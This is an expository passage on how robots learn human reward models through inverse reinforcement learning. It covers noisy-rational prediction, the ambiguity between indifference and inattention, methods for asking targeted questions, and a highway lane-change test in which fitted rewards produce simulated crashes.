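# When learned reward models fail to explain human behaviour: causes, dangers and remedies in human-robot interaction

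## How a robot predicts people from a learned reward

Human-robot interaction is the part of robotics that deals with machines working close to people, such as automated cars in traffic, drones in occupied rooms and robot arms in kitchens. These machines have to plan their motion before the people around them act, so they need to predict what those people will do. One common method is to assume that a person is pursuing something and infer what it is from their past behaviour. The result is a learned reward model, a function that scores states or actions by how much the person is assumed to want them. The robot can then use these scores to calculate what the person is likely to do next.

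People often act in ways that a learned reward function doesn't explain. Sometimes the recorded behaviour didn't contain enough information to determine the right function, and sometimes the right function wasn't among those the robot could consider. The robot may then move into a space where someone is about to stand, or treat so much of the room as dangerous that it stops moving. Following a prediction from recorded behaviour to robot motion helps show where these errors arise.

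### From recorded behaviour to weights

A robot learns a reward from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing the relevant activity. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% of these as too short, too circular or too noisy.

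The designers then choose the features. A feature is a measured aspect of behaviour, such as the distance to another car. For the taxis there were 22 of them, all simple counts: miles on interstates, miles on slow roads, number of hard left turns and so on. Each feature gets a weight, written θ, which stands for how much the person cares about it. The usual way to combine them is a plain weighted sum, which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, write for a human driver as

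R(s, a) = Σᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

Here s is the current state (where everyone is and how fast they are moving), and a is the action, or short sequence of actions, that the person might take. φᵢ is the value of the i-th feature for that state and action, θᵢ is its weight, and Σᵢ means "add up over all features". R is the reward. The driver model that Siebinga and colleagues examine has features for keeping a preferred speed, keeping to the lane, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The designers fix these features in advance for every driver and situation, and only the weights come from data.

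Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds the weights by working from observed behaviour back to a reward that would account for it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In the taxi study, the procedure starts with a guess at the weights, calculates which routes a driver with those weights would tend to take, and compares them with the real routes. It then adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the feature's average in the demonstrations and its average under the current weights. For example, if real drivers averaged eight interstate miles per trip and the current weights produce five, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The fitting stops when the averages match, and the weights are then the ones that make the recorded trips most probable.

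*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) pointed out that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, every weight in the reward is zero, so all routes are equally good and whatever the drivers did was optimal. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes IRL as inherently ill-posed for this reason. Ziebart and colleagues deal with the ambiguity using the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' feature averages, they choose the one that adds no preference beyond what those averages require. This determines which distribution to use but doesn't prove that the learned weights match the drivers' own.

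### From weights to a probability for each action

Nobody follows their own preferences perfectly, so a prediction that puts all its probability on the single best action will soon be wrong. The standard fix is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It rests on the assumption that people choose better actions more often, in a particular exponential proportion:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

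P(a | s) is the probability that a person in state s takes action a. Q is the value of that action under the weights θ, counting both its own reward and the reward the person can expect afterwards. The denominator sums over every action a′ open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to one. β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how closely the predicted behaviour follows the modelled reward.

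A small example shows what β does. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) model a walker who wants to reach a target by the shortest route, so the value of a step is the negative of the total distance she will walk if she takes it first. Suppose the target is a door 10 metres away and she is choosing a direction for her next two metres. If she heads straight for the door, the total is 10 metres. If she veers off by about 55 degrees, she will still be nine metres from the door after those two metres, so the total is 11. If she turns round, she will have 12 metres left, so the total is 14.

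| Next two metres | Value Q | Probability, β = 1 | Probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the door | −10 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Veering to one side | −11 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Turning back | −14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the values. The three values are 0, 1 and 4 below the best, so with β = 1 the exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 1.39, gives the probabilities in the middle column. With β = 0.1 the differences shrink to a tenth, and the three actions become nearly equally likely. At β = 0 each would have a probability of exactly one third, and as β grows the probability of the straight line approaches 1.

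β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predictions as they were, which is why many authors, Ziebart and colleagues among them, leave β out of the formula, in effect setting it to 1.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom of choice, a theory from mathematical psychology about how people pick among separate options. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives some justification for the formula, explaining that it describes the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between actions and can put only a limited amount of effort, set by β, into finding out which are good.

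### From probabilities to robot motion

In the last step, a program called the planner uses the prediction of the person to choose the robot's motion. In the work of Fisac and colleagues, the robot is a small quadcopter crossing a room where someone is walking. The software applies the noisy-rational formula to the walker's present position to get a probability for each place she could reach in the next time step. It then repeats this from each of those places, and so on, until it has a map of where she might be at every moment over the next few seconds. For each point on a candidate flight path, the planner adds up the probability that she will be within collision range when the robot gets there, and rejects the point if the total is above 1%. The whole calculation repeats as new measurements of the walker arrive.

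At this stage, β affects where the quadcopter can fly. In the table, turning back has a probability of 1.3% at β = 1, just over the quadcopter's limit. At β = 2, the probability would be 0.03%, and the planner would treat the space behind the walker as free.

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person doesn't react to the robot. That assumption is hard to keep on a road, where drivers brake and swerve for each other. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) therefore use a planner that predicts how a driver with the learned reward would respond to each action the automated car could take, then picks the action with the best outcome for the car. Their car merged in front of people to make them slow down. According to *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), explicit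 models of the person's reward remain a common choice for robots that try to influence people. If the learned reward is wrong, this kind of planner may choose an action that depends on a reaction the driver doesn't have.

### Why roboticists took to reward models

The main alternative is to learn directly from large datasets how people tend to move, based on their recent movements, without learning a reward. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, calls these predictors pattern-based and says they are popular with companies building automated cars. In her account, they need a lot of data and tend to do badly in situations unlike their training data. Reward-based predictors are more reliable in unfamiliar situations, but she adds that they are highly sensitive to how well the model is designed.

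The steadiness comes from trying to learn preferences rather than particular actions. A record of which way a driver turned at one junction is of little use at another, but a dislike of hard left turns applies at both. Ng and Russell called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining the appeal of IRL for self-driving cars. The taxi study supports this. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights for all destinations, using a fifth of the usable trips, and tested it on the rest. Given only the start and end of a trip, the model predicted a route that shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and all the trips came from the same drivers and the same city. Ziebart, Ratliff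 and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, later applied the idea to people on foot, with a cost function meant to carry over to rearranged rooms and entirely different places, so that a robot could balance its own travel time against getting in people's way.

### Predicting people and learning what they want

So far the reward has been the person's own. The walker wants to get to the door, and the quadcopter needs to know this only to keep clear of her. Roboticists also use the same mathematics to learn what a person wants the robot to do. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) reasoned that it is hard to write down how a good driver trades off one aim against another, so the machine should learn the trade-off from an expert and then drive by it. *Driving with Style* (2019) describes a planner for automated cars whose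 own linear reward gets its weights from human driving, and reports that these weights did better than ones motion-planning experts had tuned by hand.

People sometimes teach a robot by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot arm carrying a cup. The user pushes the arm down because she wants cups to stay close to the table, and the robot treats the push as evidence about the reward it should follow.

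The two uses can fail differently even when they share every formula above. A robot that has the wrong reward for a pedestrian mispredicts where she will be, whereas one that has the wrong reward for its user may do the wrong job without making any bad predictions. Each further correction can then make things worse if the robot misreads it too.

### Where the process breaks

The hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions the robot can consider. With a linear reward, it is the set of all weighted sums of the chosen features. Most of what can go wrong depends on whether the person's true reward function is in this set.

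Suppose a colleague always walks to the coffee machine along the same corridor, which is both the shortest and the quietest route. A robot with features for distance and noise can explain her habit by either one, and both explanations fit every recorded walk perfectly. This is called underspecification: the right answer is in the hypothesis space, but the data don't single it out. The two explanations predict different routes when a noisy meeting spills into the corridor. If she chose the corridor because it was quiet, a robot that attributed her habit to distance will look for her in the wrong place. A few walks recorded on noisy days would have shown which explanation was right.

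More recordings of the same kind won't help when no hypothesis the robot can represent includes the true cause of the behaviour. This problem is called misspecification, and its simplest form is a missing feature. In Bobu and colleagues' cup example, the robot has no feature for distance to the table, so no setting of its weights represents "keep the cup low". A feature can also be present in the wrong form. For example, a model that penalises every departure from a normal walking pace can't explain well why someone runs for a train.

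A model can also be wrong about how people choose, even when its reward is right. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested this with routes across a grid on a web page. When participants were offered one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5% took the left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, equally short and nearly identical to the one already there. The noisy-rational model treats each route as a separate option, so its predicted share for the left fell to 23%, but 41% of participants went left. People seem to have more or less chosen a side first and given little weight to the near-copies. The group was small, at 37 people, but the gap between prediction and behaviour is wide, and it would matter for a robot choosing which side of a person to pass on.

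The noisy-rational model also makes an assumption about how far ahead people look. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out that standard IRL treats people as adding up rewards over the whole future. Someone who steps off the kerb thinking only about the nearest lane will look odd under that assumption, even if the model is right about what she wants. When they allowed foresight to be limited and to vary with the situation, the share of actions predicted correctly on held-out episodes rose from 0.549 to 0.647 in a simulated street-crossing task and from 0.629 to 0.718 in a highway overtaking task. The learned reward was consistent with the one from the standard method, which suggests that the gain came mostly from the account of planning. But their model mixes several planners, which also gives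 it more freedom to fit the data than a single planner has.

A low β can mean that the robot's model is missing something, although it is traditionally taken to mean that the person is irrational and her actions have little to do with her interests. Suppose the walker in the table turns back. That move is about twenty times as probable under β = 0.1 as under β = 1, so anyone fitting β to her behaviour would conclude that she was acting almost at random, even if she was going back for a phone she had left on her desk. In an experiment by Fisac and colleagues, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot had no information about. Their detour was sensible, but it looked irrational under the robot's model. Fisac and colleagues therefore call β "model confidence" and estimate it in real time, as a sign of how well the robot's model currently explains the person.

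## What sparse demonstrations leave undetermined, and how a robot can ask

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding it through the motion a few times. She keeps the cup upright on every run, but she passes a laptop at 10 centimetres on one run and 40 on the next. The robot has a feature for distance to the laptop, so the right reward is in its hypothesis space, but it can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a way for the robot to find out, starting from a model that shows why the demonstrations alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

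### Indifference and inattention look the same

The noisy-rational model has one coefficient β for the whole person. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own coefficient, βᵢ, which stands for how closely the demonstrator attended to that feature. The probability of a demonstrated path τ is then

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the i-th feature added up along the path, and ∝ means "proportional to". The two unknowns βᵢ and θᵢ appear only as a product. If she doesn't care about the laptop, θᵢ = 0 and the laptop drops out of the sum. If she cares but wasn't attending, βᵢ = 0 and it drops out just the same. Both explanations give every path the same probability, so no number of recordings of this kind can favour one over the other.

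The same thing happens between the extremes. If two paths differ only by one unit of laptop distance and βᵢθᵢ = 0.7, she will choose the path farther from the laptop about twice as often as the nearer one. That fits someone with βᵢ = 1 and θᵢ = 0.7 just as well as someone with βᵢ = 0.1 and θᵢ = 7, who cares ten times as much about the distance but attends to it a tenth as closely. More demonstrations would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would not show how to split it between βᵢ and θᵢ.

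A single β for the whole person rescales all the weights together, so it leaves the robot's trade-offs unchanged. With a separate β for each feature, one weight can grow while the others stay fixed, which changes trade-offs such as the one between keeping the cup low and keeping it away from the laptop. Standard IRL uses the same β for every feature, so when the distance from the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, it infers a low weight for that distance and the robot learns to carry coffee close to the laptop.

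Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved more generally that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a reward plus a decision procedure, which includes all her biases and lapses and turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some decision procedure produces that behaviour from that reward, trivially so because the procedure could ignore the reward. More surprisingly, a preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Someone who competently pursues a reward acts exactly like someone who pursues the opposite reward and gets everything backwards, and the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The proof assumes the observer already knows the behaviour completely, so more data wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner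 needs some assumption that observation can't supply. For the coffee cup, it would be useful to assume something about what the teacher was attending to, and when.

### Features that never vary

Data can also be uninformative because a feature didn't vary. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a ground robot that learns which terrain to drive on. The training area has grass, dirt and road but no water. The taxi study's fitting procedure compares two averages, which are both zero for water, so the weight on water stays at its starting value. In the example, the robot then drives into the first water it meets.

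Ellis and colleagues address this by treating uncertain weights as bad ones. Their software calculates how probable each possible value of each weight is, given the demonstrations. When the probabilities for a weight are close to even, it uses the lowest of those values. In a simulated village, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, without any further demonstrations. But such a robot will also avoid unfamiliar terrain that is harmless.

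Another remedy is to observe people in different environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to determine a reward up to scale and a constant offset, neither of which affects behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough when people's choices follow a noisy-rational model. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that the reward stays ambiguous with one environment and one person.

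These results would solve the ground robot's problem, since it only needs to see someone drive near water. They don't solve the problem in the coffee cup example, because they assume that the observer knows how the person's choices relate to her reward. If the researchers moved the laptop to the other end of the table and she still attended only to the cup, βᵢθᵢ would still be close to zero.

### Bad outcomes and catastrophic ones

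Another gap in the data arises because competent people avoid bad outcomes. Recordings of good driving don't show anyone scraping the kerb or hitting a pedestrian, so many rewards fit them, including some that make hitting a pedestrian barely worse than scraping the kerb. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) shows that IRL has difficulty telling catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones for this reason. This may do no harm while the robot can avoid both, but it matters when the robot has to accept some risk of one to reduce the risk of the other.

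Their solution relies on people becoming much more careful when a catastrophe is possible. In their model, a person chooses a level of care c along with each action. The action succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, which is half the time at level 1, three-quarters of the time at level 2 and about 99.9% of the time at level 10. Each extra level halves the chance of failure, while the model's penalty for care rises only in proportion to c.

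A simplified case shows why this reveals the size of a penalty. Suppose each level of care halves the chance of failure but adds a penalty of 1, and a failure carries a penalty of 10. Going from level 2 to level 3 cuts the chance of failure from 1/4 to 1/8, which lowers the expected penalty for failure by 1.25, more than the 1 it adds. Going on to level 4 would lower it by only 0.63, so a sensible person stops at 3. If the penalty for failure is 1,000, the same calculation takes her to level 9. She adds roughly one level each time the penalty for failure doubles. Her route might be identical in both cases, so a learner that looked only at the route could not tell a penalty of 10 from one of 1,000.

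Hanslope and Aitchison tested this in a four-by-six grid with a cliff. Standard maximum entropy IRL underestimated the penalty for falling even after 10,000 demonstrations. When the data included the level of care, chosen from 14 levels, 100 optimal demonstrations were enough to recover how severe the fall was, as were ten demonstrations by one of the authors. The improvement evidently came from the different kind of data, since the standard method had at least a hundred times as many demonstrations.

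In the grid, though, care is a number that the demonstrator sets and the learner reads. A robot watching someone carry a knife would have to estimate care from signs such as slow movements or a firm grip, which a beginner might also show when carrying a spoon. A version of the βᵢθᵢ problem also arises here. The doctoral thesis *Catastrophic events in robotics and climate* (Hanslope, 2026) describes demonstrators whose care depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. A likely small accident and an unlikely large one can justify the same care, so the learner also needs to know how likely the person thinks each accident is.

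The lack of bad outcomes in training data also affects reward models that are very different from a weighted sum of features. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three recent models that score a robot's performance from video, and compared their rankings with those of human evaluators. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52–62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. All three models gave high scores to a video in which a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid.

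The falling accuracy doesn't prove that a lack of failure examples is the cause, because harder tasks may also be harder to judge from video. But when Tian and colleagues gave one of the models videos of real failures as examples, its rankings moved closer to people's. They want roboticists to collect and publish many more such videos. That is practical for spilled nuts and toppled bowls, but not for injuries. Signs of carefulness would be most useful there, because nobody has to get hurt to produce them.

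### How the robot works out what to ask

In the table example, Merker and colleagues' method starts with a list of candidate features. A large language model reads a description of the task and removes the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then calculates each remaining feature's variance, or how widely its values spread around their average, across the initial demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they care about it and attend to it, so a high variance suggests that the demonstrator neglected the feature, for whatever reason.

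How much variance counts as high depends on the feature. A spread of five centimetres might be large for the height of the cup but small for the distance to a person. The researchers simulate demonstrators who pursue every combination of the features, and measure how much each feature varies within samples of ten demonstrations. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for demonstrators who pursue it and one for those who don't. If the observed variance in laptop distance is five times as probable under the second distribution as under the first, any set of neglected features that includes the laptop gains a factor of five over the same set without it. The software multiplies these probabilities across all the features, factors in how relevant the language model judged each feature to be, and picks the most probable set.

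The robot then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, using a fixed sentence with the feature's name filled in, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. She should now keep a consistent distance from the laptop if she was distracted before, but if she is indifferent, the distance should keep varying even though she is thinking about it.

Finally, the software fits the reward again to all the demonstrations, using the same weights θ throughout but two sets of coefficients βᵢ. For the initial demonstrations, it sets βᵢ low for the neglected features and high for the rest. For the new ones, it does the opposite. The laptop's weight now comes mainly from the demonstrations in which she was thinking about the laptop, and the weight on keeping the cup upright comes mainly from the earlier ones. The method can separate the two factors in the product βᵢθᵢ because it assumes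 a value for βᵢ, on the basis that people attend to what the robot has just asked them to attend to. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some such assumption is unavoidable, and this one is more plausible than assuming that people attend to everything equally.

### What the tests found

In simulation, the demonstrator gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five targeted ones. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by taking the 20 test paths it rated highest and calculating how good they were under the true reward, as a fraction of the range across all test paths. Their method recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. The advantage held for each of the four features, but when two were neglected at once, its size depended on the pair. When the demonstrator neglected the cup's height above the table,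 the learned reward was nearly right from the start, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to be low anyway. This was a favourable test, because the simulated demonstrators followed the same formula that the software uses for learning.

People don't always give the demonstrations a robot needs, so the researchers also ran a study with 12 participants and a real robot arm. Everyone started from the same set of demonstrations and added three new ones for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was the distance to a person in one task and the distance to the laptop in the other. Each participant did this in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry the cup according to its current reward, and after hearing an explanation that named the neglected feature.

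| Condition | Change in reward score | Workload (0–100) | Participants preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |

Only the explanations improved the reward, and the difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant. The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the worst path and the best. Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

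Most of the gain seems to come from the refitting. The researchers used the two sets of coefficients only in the explanation condition, because it was the only one in which they had told people what to attend to. When they refitted those demonstrations with equal coefficients, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When they used the two sets in all three conditions, explanations still did better, but not significantly. Knowing what the person had in mind while demonstrating apparently helped the robot more than any improvement in the demonstrations themselves.

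The explanations changed people's demonstrations, but not quite as intended. On average, people kept hardly any further from the laptop after an explanation than without one. Instead, they mainly took less care over everything else. They also interpreted the robot's uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" differently. Some took it as a request to keep as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a comfortable working distance and ended up closer than before.

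The study also left out the harder parts of the problem. It tested the question and the refitting with 12 participants, but not the diagnosis that comes before them, because the explanation always named the correct feature. The researchers also told everyone in advance that all four objectives mattered, and nobody was indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method can tell a person who doesn't care about a feature from one who didn't attend to it, which was the original puzzle. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

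The diagnosis can also miss features. It looks for those that vary a lot, but Merker and colleagues themselves mention that a feature may be hard to demonstrate because it stays constant in the training set-up. Such a feature has almost no variance, so the method would probably count it as well taught, and the robot would have no reason to ask about it. The robot also can't name a feature that isn't on its candidate list, and the language model may remove one that matters to an unusual user.

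### Asking for a choice instead

Guiding a robot arm is tiring, and people who have neglected a feature once may struggle to demonstrate well the second time. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) keep the diagnosis but have the robot do more of the work by showing the person two paths and asking which she prefers.

Before asking anything, the software revises what it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps the weights for the features the person attended to, sets those for irrelevant features close to zero, and discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. Then it looks for the two paths that would reduce its uncertainty the most if the person compared them. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the laptop, so the two paths usually differ in their distance from it.

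Standard preference learning starts from the uncorrected demonstrations and has to use its first questions to correct their errors. In simulation, the new method's reward scores were 13.0% higher than those of standard preference learning after five questions, on average across 20 set-ups, and 30.8% higher after four questions in the most favourable case. In a study with another 12 people, correcting the starting point and naming the feature each improved the learned reward, and doing both worked best. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the earlier group, who had guided the arm by hand. Overall workload was also lower, but not significantly.

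This study again gave the robot the correct diagnosis, but the simulations show the effect of a wrong one. When the software mistakenly flagged a feature that the person had taught well, it discarded a good weight, and the reward was worse until the answers had replaced it. Naming a feature can also do harm. When the simulated person had neglected only one feature and judged each pair by that feature alone, the learned reward improved for a few questions and then got worse. Such answers show that she wants distance from the laptop, but not how much distance she would give up to keep the cup low.

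People can also volunteer what matters. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model takes an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks which parts of the scene are relevant. Training then penalises any reward that changes when the irrelevant parts do. If the instruction is only "stay away", the model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that combine language with demonstrations, but it works only if the person thinks to give such an instruction.

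In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses both what to ask about and how to ask. It knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as broken vases. It groups similar situations and asks most often about the groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It can ask for a correction, a ranking, a demonstration or approval of an action, or it can track where the person looks. The choice depends on how much each form of feedback has taught the robot so far, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond.

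In four simulated environments, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives, sometimes by taking longer routes. Some forms of question also let people say whether a side effect is mild or severe, a difference that Hanslope and Aitchison infer less directly, from carefulness. The designers still have to decide how much worse "severe" is, and here they gave it twice the penalty of "mild". The method also assumes that every answer is accurate. That looks optimistic, because people in the laptop study understood one short sentence in two opposite ways.

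All these methods need someone who can answer. A household robot can ask its owner about the laptop, but an automated car can't ask the driver in the next lane why she is slowing down. Its designers have to rely on recordings, and collecting more won't help if the reward has the wrong form.

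## Reward functions with the wrong parts: a test on highway lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues used recordings of thousands of lane changes on German highways to show how badly a reward function of the wrong form can predict drivers' behaviour. They rebuilt the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues, whose automated car merged in front of people to make them slow down. They then fitted the model to the recordings, in which every driver had changed lanes safely. When simulated drivers with the fitted rewards faced the same traffic, only 40% changed lanes safely and 27% crashed.

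### A driver model from a simulator

The original model comes from a driving simulator with a view from above. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes learning the model's weights from one person, who drove among automated cars that followed fixed routes. Ten people later drove in the simulator near a car that used the model to plan. When the car's own reward favoured a low speed for the person, it merged in front of them, and they drove significantly slower than when it had no such aim. The model didn't predict exactly how they would slow down, but it got the direction right, which was enough for the manoeuvre to work.

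This is weak evidence about real traffic. Siebinga and colleagues point out that people in such a game have no sense of risk or motion, so they may respond differently on a road. Siebinga's team chose this model because Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had published its mathematics and code in enough detail for others to rebuild it.

### The four features

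Drivers may behave differently when they know they are being recorded, so Siebinga and colleagues wanted footage of people who didn't know. They used highD, a collection of about 110,000 vehicle paths. Drones filmed the vehicles on six highways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018, according to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026). Each recording covers roughly 420 metres of road, and the average vehicle is in view for 14 seconds.

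The reward for each driver is a weighted sum of four features:

R = θ₁ (v − v_d)² + θ₂ exp(−c(y − y_lane)²) + θ₃ exp(−c(y − y_edge)²) + θ₄ G(x − xₒ, y − yₒ)

The first feature depends on the driver's speed v and the speed she would like, v_d, which the researchers took to be the highest speed in her recording. The second depends on how far her sideways position y is from the centre of a lane, and the third on how far it is from the edge of the road. The second and third are bell curves, and c sets how narrow they are.

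The fourth feature, G, is meant to prevent collisions. It is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on another vehicle at (xₒ, yₒ), where x is the position along the road. Its value is highest when the centres of the two vehicles coincide and falls as they move apart. It does not depend on how fast the gap between them is closing.

Sadigh's version had a fifth feature for heading, which Siebinga and colleagues dropped because vehicles on a highway point almost straight along the road. The weights can be positive or negative, so fitting determines whether each feature is a reward or a penalty. To set the widths of the curves, the researchers tried 36 combinations on the first 15 lane changes and kept one that produced the most acceptable behaviour. In the two best combinations, G had a standard deviation of 1.4 metres across the road and either 15 or 20 metres along it.

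### Fitting one driver per lane change

The researchers took 5,581 single lane changes to the left, treated each as made by a different person, and fitted a separate set of weights to each one. As in the taxi study, the best weights are those that make the recorded path most probable. But a driver can steer and accelerate in infinitely many ways, so the researchers couldn't add up every alternative and instead used an approximation by Levine and Koltun that considers only small departures from the recorded path. They also cut each recording into pieces of five frames, or 0.2 seconds, to keep the problem manageable.

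The fitting failed on 2,302 lane changes, or 41%. In 97% of these failures, the calculation was moving strongly towards a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean that the driver liked being away from her desired speed. The approximation can break down when that happens. The researchers found no such movement in 100 randomly chosen successful fits.

One possible reason is the definition of desired speed. A driver stuck behind a truck may spend most of her 14 seconds well below her highest speed, and if the model can't account for the traffic, its fitted weight may imply that she prefers to drive slowly. Siebinga and colleagues suspect that the feature is unsuitable for real traffic, but add that forcing the weight to be a penalty might have fixed some of the fits. They didn't try this, and continued with the 3,279 lane changes that had produced usable weights.

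### Crashes, departures and short gaps

Each set of weights defined a simulated driver, which started from the same position as the real one and drove for the same length of time. At every step, it took the actions with the highest total reward over the next five frames, which corresponds to an infinite β in the noisy-rational model. It was also given the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles. Siebinga and colleagues call this a best case for the model, because each simulated driver faced the same situation its weights were learned from.

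They judged the results on two levels, following a distinction from research on driving behaviour. The tactical level is which manoeuvre a driver makes, such as changing lane or following the car ahead, and the operational level is how the driver makes it, including how much room they leave. A single measure of error can hide the difference between these levels. A path that hits a car in the next lane may be only a metre or two from the human's path, so its average distance error would look small. The developers of another controller with an IRL-based driver model had reported only average errors like this.

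| Tactical behaviour | Simulated drivers | Share | Share of recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind another vehicle | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

A simulated driver that changed lane and then hit something counts as a collision. Staying behind another vehicle is normal human behaviour, although the recorded drivers changed lane at that moment. Collisions and road departures made up 41.7% of the total, and neither appears in the recordings. If failed fits also count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the original 5,581 lane changes.

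The simulated drivers that did change lane left smaller safety margins than the human drivers in the recordings, on two measures. The first, time to collision, is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, which gives the time left before a crash if neither vehicle changes speed. Researchers often use its inverse, which rises as the danger grows and is zero when the gap is steady. At the moment of changing lane, the inverse averaged 0.47 per second for the simulated drivers and 0.19 for the humans, equivalent to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds. The second measure, the time gap, is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. It averaged 0.85 seconds for the simulated drivers and 1.05 for the humans, a difference of about six metres at typical highway speed.

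Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, so simulated and human lane changes overlapped considerably. The general pattern was also similar, with the driver closing in on the vehicle ahead and then moving out. Car following was much less realistic. People tend to drift back and forth around a comfortable gap, whereas most of the simulated drivers kept closing in and ended up tailgating. An automated car that relied on such predictions might be too cautious around ordinary drivers, or speed up beside someone about to pull out.

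### How a safe lane change produces a crash

None of the recorded drivers crashed, but the weights learned from their driving produced many collisions. Siebinga and colleagues replayed some randomly chosen cases to find out why, and traced many of the crashes to the shape of the collision feature.

Suppose a driver in the right-hand lane is 40 metres behind a truck and gaining on it at 8 metres per second. In the left-hand lane, the nearest car is 20 metres ahead of her and pulling away. She sensibly moves left, because she would otherwise reach the truck in about five seconds. The table compares the two lanes, assuming that the collision feature has a peak of 1 and a spread of 15 metres along the road, and ignoring the length of the vehicles.

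| | Staying behind the truck | Moving behind the car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to vehicle ahead | 40 m | 20 m |
| Collision feature | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Time to collision | 5 s | None, because the gap is growing |

On the distance feature, the left-hand lane scores about 14 times as bad as the right. If the penalty on this feature were large, her lane change would count as a serious mistake, and the model would give it a very low probability. Fitting makes the recorded path more probable by shrinking the penalty, so the fitted model describes a driver who doesn't much mind being close to other vehicles.

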